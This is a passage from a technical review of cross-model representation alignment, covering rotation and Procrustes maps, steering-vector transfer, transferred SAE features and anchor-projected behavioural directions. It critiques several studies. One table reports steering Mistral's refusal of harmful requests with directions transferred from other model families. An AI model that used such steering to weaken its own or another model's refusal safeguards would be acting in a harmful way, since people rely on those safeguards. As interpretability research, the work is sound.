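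Murphy and Brostow also removed whatever they could predict from word co-occurrence counts and GloVe vectors, which lowered the late-layer score only from 0.78 to 0.72. The training text could still fix the geometry, since their counts came from just 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and leave out word order and longer contexts.

### What the 92 percent measures

For the steering test, Murphy and Brostow used 17 of the models in 56 ordered pairs. The two models in each pair came from different families and were similar in size. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Because the models differ in width, the rotation preserves lengths and angles only within a matched subspace and discards everything outside it.

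In late layers, the rotated vectors raised the log-probability of the target word by 17.6, the same as the unrestricted linear map and slightly more than the receiving model's own vectors (17.3). However, the intervention was so strong that even a poorly aligned vector might have worked. The added vectors were about as long as a typical activation, and an increase of 17.6 multiplies the probability by about 44 million.

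Side effects are a stricter test. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". For a small push along $v_s$, the score of another word $t$ changes in proportion to

$$\frac{v_t\cdot v_s}{\lVert v_s\rVert},$$

so the side effects reflect how the word vectors are arranged. Murphy and Brostow measured the change in probability of 2,499 other words, once with the transferred vector and once with the receiving model's own. These are the rank correlations between the two sets of changes:

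| Depth | Rotation | Rotation with rescaling | Unrestricted linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Late layers | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The rotation's score is 92% of the linear map's at both depths. This is a ratio of two correlations, so it does not mean that the two models share 92% of their geometry or that a rotated vector has 92% of the effect of the model's own vector.

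"Rescaling" here means stretching each axis, before and after the rotation, by an amount based on each model's own variances. It closes most of the gap, so the models differ partly in how much they stretch particular directions, and such stretches can change parallelism.

Other results show that the match is approximate. With both tables of word vectors scaled to unit size, the best rotation leaves a squared Procrustes distance of 0.46 in late layers, compared with 1.20 for shuffled words and 0 for a perfect match. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own vectors and compared the side effects between families, the correlation was only 0.44 to 0.51. The transfer test gives higher values partly because it measures both sets of side effects in the same model.

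They also tested directions closer to the usual kind of concept vector. In four chat models, they computed vectors for seven personality traits as differences between average activations, then moved them between models with a rotation fitted on the activations for single words. The transferred vectors had on average 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, with a 95% interval from 38% to 78%. They did not use the trait vectors to fit the rotation, so this is good evidence that some abstract directions transfer along with ordinary words.

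### Why a rotation might be enough

Two models with the same predictions can differ by any invertible linear map of their final vectors, so it is not obvious why a rotation should do so well. Part of Murphy and Brostow's explanation is the normalisation step through which each layer reads the residual stream. In its simplest form, this step rescales a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates to a fixed length:

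$$n(h) = \sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Suppose we double the first coordinate of every vector in a two-dimensional model. Normalisation gives the same results as before for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so to undo the stretch, the next weight matrix would have to leave both vectors, and therefore every vector, unchanged. But (1, 1) has become (2, 1), which normalises to about (1.26, 0.63) instead of (1, 1), so no weight matrix can undo the stretch for all three vectors. Murphy and Brostow prove that, with this kind of normalisation, the next layer can compensate only for a rotation and an overall change of scale.

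The angles in a single model's residual stream are therefore not arbitrary. But as Murphy and Brostow point out, two separately trained models could still have different angles. They also trained small image models with a different operation in place of normalisation, and the rotation did no worse relative to the linear map. That test is inconclusive because the replacement also rules out most stretches.

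One conjecture is that models trained on different data about the same world learn the same relations among concepts, so their concept vectors could differ only by a rotation. Some evidence comes from 19 image classifiers trained without text to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. Rotated vectors from language models raised the score of the intended class in every pairing, but by only 23% as much as the classifier's own vectors. For vectors moved from classifiers to language models, the figure was 20%. About two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers also went to closely related classes. Overlapping training text cannot explain this transfer. The results suggest that language models and image classifiers share some broad categories but much less of the finer detail.

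The main experiments cover only single-token words and models without chat training. The derivatives also describe the average effect of small changes, but the steering used large ones.

### Steps between items across models

Shang and colleagues compare steps instead of steering. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the vectors for item $i$ in two models after alignment. Their measure is

$$\cos(a_i-a_j,\ b_i-b_j),$$

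which is 1 if the step from item $j$ to item $i$ points the same way in both models. It differs from parallelism as defined earlier, which compares two steps for the same concept within one model.

The study tested 19 language models and 25 image models. It reduced each model's vectors to 500 principal components and whitened them, so that every direction had equal variance. It fitted one rotation per pair of models on 10,000 items and measured 10,000 steps between other items. The items were either image captions or concepts, and each concept was represented by the average over its examples.

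Between language models, the average cosine was 0.73 for captions and 0.91 for concepts, while untrained networks scored near zero. When Shang and colleagues instead took the cosine between the two models' vectors for the same item, the average was only 0.36. They conclude that models share the directions between items more than the items' positions.

That contrast comes mainly from how they treat the average vector. They subtract each model's mean before fitting the rotation and add it back before comparing positions. Suppose two models agree perfectly once centred, but their means are perpendicular to each other and to every centred vector, and the means and centred vectors all have length 1. Every step is then identical in both models, yet once the means are added back, the cosine between the two models' vectors for any item is only 0.5. Without the means, the two measures should give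 about the same result for randomly chosen items. The high cosines are evidence of agreement, but of much the same kind as a good Procrustes fit.

The whitening also makes the test easier to pass than "rotation only" suggests, because stretching one model's space relative to the other's doesn't change the whitened cosines. Murphy and Brostow use a rotation without whitening, which is a stricter test.

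A cosine of 0.91 still allows the parallelism within each model to differ somewhat. Suppose two gender steps have a parallelism of 0.6 in model A, and each has a cosine of 0.91 with its counterpart in model B. If the mismatches are unrelated, the parallelism in B will be about $0.91^2\times0.6\approx0.50$. Shang and colleagues picked their pairs at random, and most random pairs are far apart in meaning, so steps between close concepts such as "king" and "queen" may match less well than average. They also split the concepts at random, so a test concept could have close relatives among those used to fit the rotation.

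A simulation tested the measure on pairs of 64-dimensional representations with known correlations between 0.1 and 0.9. A rotation recovered the true correlation with an average error of −0.004. An unrestricted linear map overestimated it by 0.063 on average, and gave 0.151 when the true value was 0.1. More flexible maps can therefore make two models look more alike than they are, even on new items.

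Another simulation tested the paper's explanation for the lower caption scores. It used two artificial spaces with 84 concepts, and each sample was a weighted mixture of concepts. Reducing the agreement between concepts also reduced the agreement between samples. Building samples as mixtures nearly guarantees this result, so it does not show that real captions work the same way. A simpler explanation is that averaging many examples of a concept removes details that the models represent differently.

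### Labelled features from one model in several others

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid training and labelling a new SAE for every model. They took an SAE for Gemma 2 2B whose features already had descriptions, such as "Chess-related terminology and figures", and mapped those features into versions of GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama. To fit each map, they ran 500,000 short texts through both models and recorded the highest activation of every feature in each text.

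In a search test by Puri and colleagues on 454 neurons in Llama, a Procrustes map nearly always ranked the correct neuron first. Linear regression did almost as well with 10,000 texts but fell close to chance with 500,000. This drop probably reflects a problem with the fit, since Puri and colleagues, unlike Murphy and Brostow, did not penalise large weights. Their results therefore don't show that a Procrustes map beats a well-fitted linear map.

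The steering experiment used ten concepts, such as gardening and video games, each built from a combination of features. Another language model judged whether the generated text expressed the concept. A score of 100 means that every generated text did, and 0 means no increase over unsteered text. The Procrustes vectors scored about 24 in GPT-2 and Qwen, between 27 and 55 in single layers of Llama, and 85 when added to five Llama layers at once. Random vectors scored between 1 and 8. Each score is for the steering strength that worked best, and the scores do not measure whether the text still made sense.

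A separate comparison used steering vectors computed from example texts in Gemma and in Llama. Across five Llama layers, the vectors transferred from Gemma scored an average of 32, and Llama's own averaged 38. The gap was largest in layer 19, where the transferred vectors scored 37 and Llama's own scored 51. In layer 3 the transferred vectors did slightly better, but both scores were below 20.

### Behavioural directions described by anchor texts

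In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) describe a direction by its cosines with the activations for 300 fixed texts, called anchors, instead of fitting a rotation. Let $\hat A$ be the matrix whose rows are one model's anchor activations, centred and scaled to length 1. A direction $v$ of length 1 becomes the list $\hat A v$, which has 300 entries in every model and doesn't change if the model's activation space is rotated. To steer a new model, they average the lists from several other models into a list $c$ and convert it to a vector $\hat A^{\mathsf T}c$, using the new model's $\hat A$.

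Kim and Han computed directions for ten behaviours in chat versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma. Among the first four, the lists for the same behaviour had an average cosine of 0.79. Some of these directions may partly reflect differences between datasets. The positive examples for toxicity, for instance, were online comments and the negative ones were news articles, so a direction that separates comments from news would also count as a match. Kim and Han also chose the layer in each model that gave the highest agreement between families.

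They then steered Mistral with directions from the other four families. The numbers are changes in each behaviour's score between the strongest push away from it and the strongest push towards it:

| Behaviour | Transferred direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
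| Anger instead of joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

The transferred directions for sentiment and emotion had less than half the effect of Mistral's own directions. The conversion back to a vector could explain some of this loss. Even if all the models had identical geometry, the conversion would return $\hat A^{\mathsf T}\hat A v$ instead of $v$, which exaggerates the directions in which the anchors vary most.

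Steering did not shift gender and race bias in a consistent direction. Strong steering either way made biased answers more common, and Mistral's own directions had a similar effect, so the transfer was probably not the cause. Steering either way along the mathematics direction reduced the share of correct answers from 64% to about 4%. Random vectors of the same length reduced it to about 15%, so most of the damage came from the strength of the steering.

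Gemma was the clear exception. Its lists had an average cosine of 0.19 with those of the other families, and the cosine was slightly negative for factual questions and scientific reasoning. A classifier trained on the other four families to tell the ten behaviours apart was right 16% of the time on Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing. When one of the other families was held out for testing instead, accuracy averaged 83%.

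Gemma does not seem to lack the shared concepts, since Puri and colleagues used a Gemma model as the source for all their transfers. Murphy and Brostow also found slightly lower agreement for Gemma-3, at 0.66 to 0.71, and it was the only family in which a few coordinates dominated the word vectors. If Gemma 2, the version Kim and Han used, also has such coordinates, they could dominate its cosines with the anchors and hide agreement in the other coordinates. Repeating the anchor test after rescaling each model's coordinates would show whether this is the cause.
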